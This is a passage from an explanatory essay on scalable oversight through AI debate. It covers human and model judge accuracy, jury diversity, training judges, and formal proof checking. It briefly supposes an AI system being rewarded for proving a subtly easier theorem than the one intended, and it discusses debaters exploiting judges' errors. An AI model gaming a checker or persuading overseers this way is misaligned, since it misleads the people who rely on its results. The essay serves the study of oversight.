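The actual 62.5% was lower, as we would expect if group members made the same errors, although 72 groups are too few to be sure. Voting also made accuracy before the debate look worse. Individuals were right roughly 47% of the time at that point, and by Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority vote among people who are right less than half the time is less accurate than one of them alone.

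Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people who had read the same debate talked it over for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In another, each person discussed the debate with two language models, which argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference chance could easily produce.

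Experiments with model judges suggest that discussion may fail partly because outnumbered judges abandon correct answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the rules required a consensus, lone dissenters changed their answers 54% of the time. Without that rule, dissenters with the right answer gave it up more often than dissenters with the wrong answer corrected it.

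Panels of different models did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while it slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies. But Carro and colleagues also gave the different models different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Enlarging the panels from three to seven members made no reliable difference.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that juries could make judges' systematic errors harder to exploit, but predicts that larger juries will not help if their members share a bias.

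However, diversity alone does not make up for missing expertise. If only one juror in five understands buoyancy, the other four can outvote that juror. Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the juror who understands is much surer than the rest. It may be better to treat a lone dissent as a reason to call in a specialist, so that the dissenter doesn't have to win the vote.

### Finding and training better judges

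*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests looking for "superjudges", modelled on the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. These were amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. Much of their success came from methods that others could learn. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved accuracy one to two years later. Training for debate judges might include practice, tournaments and argument mapping, which means diagramming how claims support one another.

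The comparison has two weaknesses. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but judges of the hardest debates may never find out. Debaters also learn to persuade whoever is judging, whereas world events don't adapt to the person forecasting them. Training superjudges would therefore remove some of the judges' flaws and give debaters a reason to look for others.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps people check AI outputs. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters after several rounds of fact-checking, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may not explain all of this, because the researchers reused the same sentences and the participants may have changed. The quoted evidence that had helped earlier no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its ratings and confidence now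 lowered accuracy. Organisers who train judges may therefore need to retest which kinds of assistance help them.

All of this practice was on one task, and we don't yet know whether judging ability carries over to new fields. Irving and Askell say that debate needs this ability to carry over, especially to questions with no known answer. Superforecasters are an encouraging precedent because they predicted many kinds of events, but forecasting is a different skill from evaluating an argument between two opponents.

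Carro and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether what people learn from one debate helps them answer a related question. Participants might read about US policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an accident in 2000 involving a supersonic aircraft. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The 58.4% was not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so the result is at most a hint that people learned something general about the topic.

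Choosing judges who doubt themselves might help a little. In the same study, people who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, but this could also be due to chance. General training in argument would not teach a judge the facts of a subject, such as what a prime number is. Judges would have to study the subject itself, which could take years at the edge of a specialised field.

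### Letting a computer check the proof

In mathematics, a judge can sometimes accept a conclusion without assessing the argument for it. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and persuasive writing has no effect on the result.

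Formal proof can save judges a lot of work, as the Kepler conjecture shows. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that filled hundreds of pages and relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the expert referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which the team completed in 2014. People can now know that the conjecture is true without relying on the referees or following the argument.

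Somebody does still have to read the theorem. The formal version describes spheres of radius 1 by their centres, which must be at least 2 units apart. It states that every such arrangement has some constant c for which, whenever r is at least 1:

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

A reader has to recognise this as Kepler's claim. If somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 as the minimum distance, the statement would describe spheres with wide gaps between them, and a short argument about volume would prove it. The checker would accept that proof, because it tests only whether the proof establishes the statement as typed, not whether the statement is the theorem people wanted.

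Reading a few definitions is far easier than checking hundreds of pages of proof, but it still takes some expertise. The risk of proving the wrong theorem is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts them, because a subtly easier theorem would earn the same reward. Debate could help, since an opponent who spots a wrong number in the statement, such as a 3 that should be a 2, can point to it and explain the error.

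Most questions about plans, values or safety have no formal statement to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. In one of its examples, a rule that mentions gender needs a way to recognise it, but researchers found that commercial systems with a 1% error rate on white men misclassified black women up to 34% of the time. A proof that an AI system follows such a rule would still rely on the faulty classifications.

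Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions that no proof checker can confirm. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a certain load if the steel has a certain strength, but someone has to test the steel. Developers might prove that an AI agent's software never makes a payment above a set limit. To show that the agent is safe, they would also have to say which other actions could do harm, including ones nobody has thought of.
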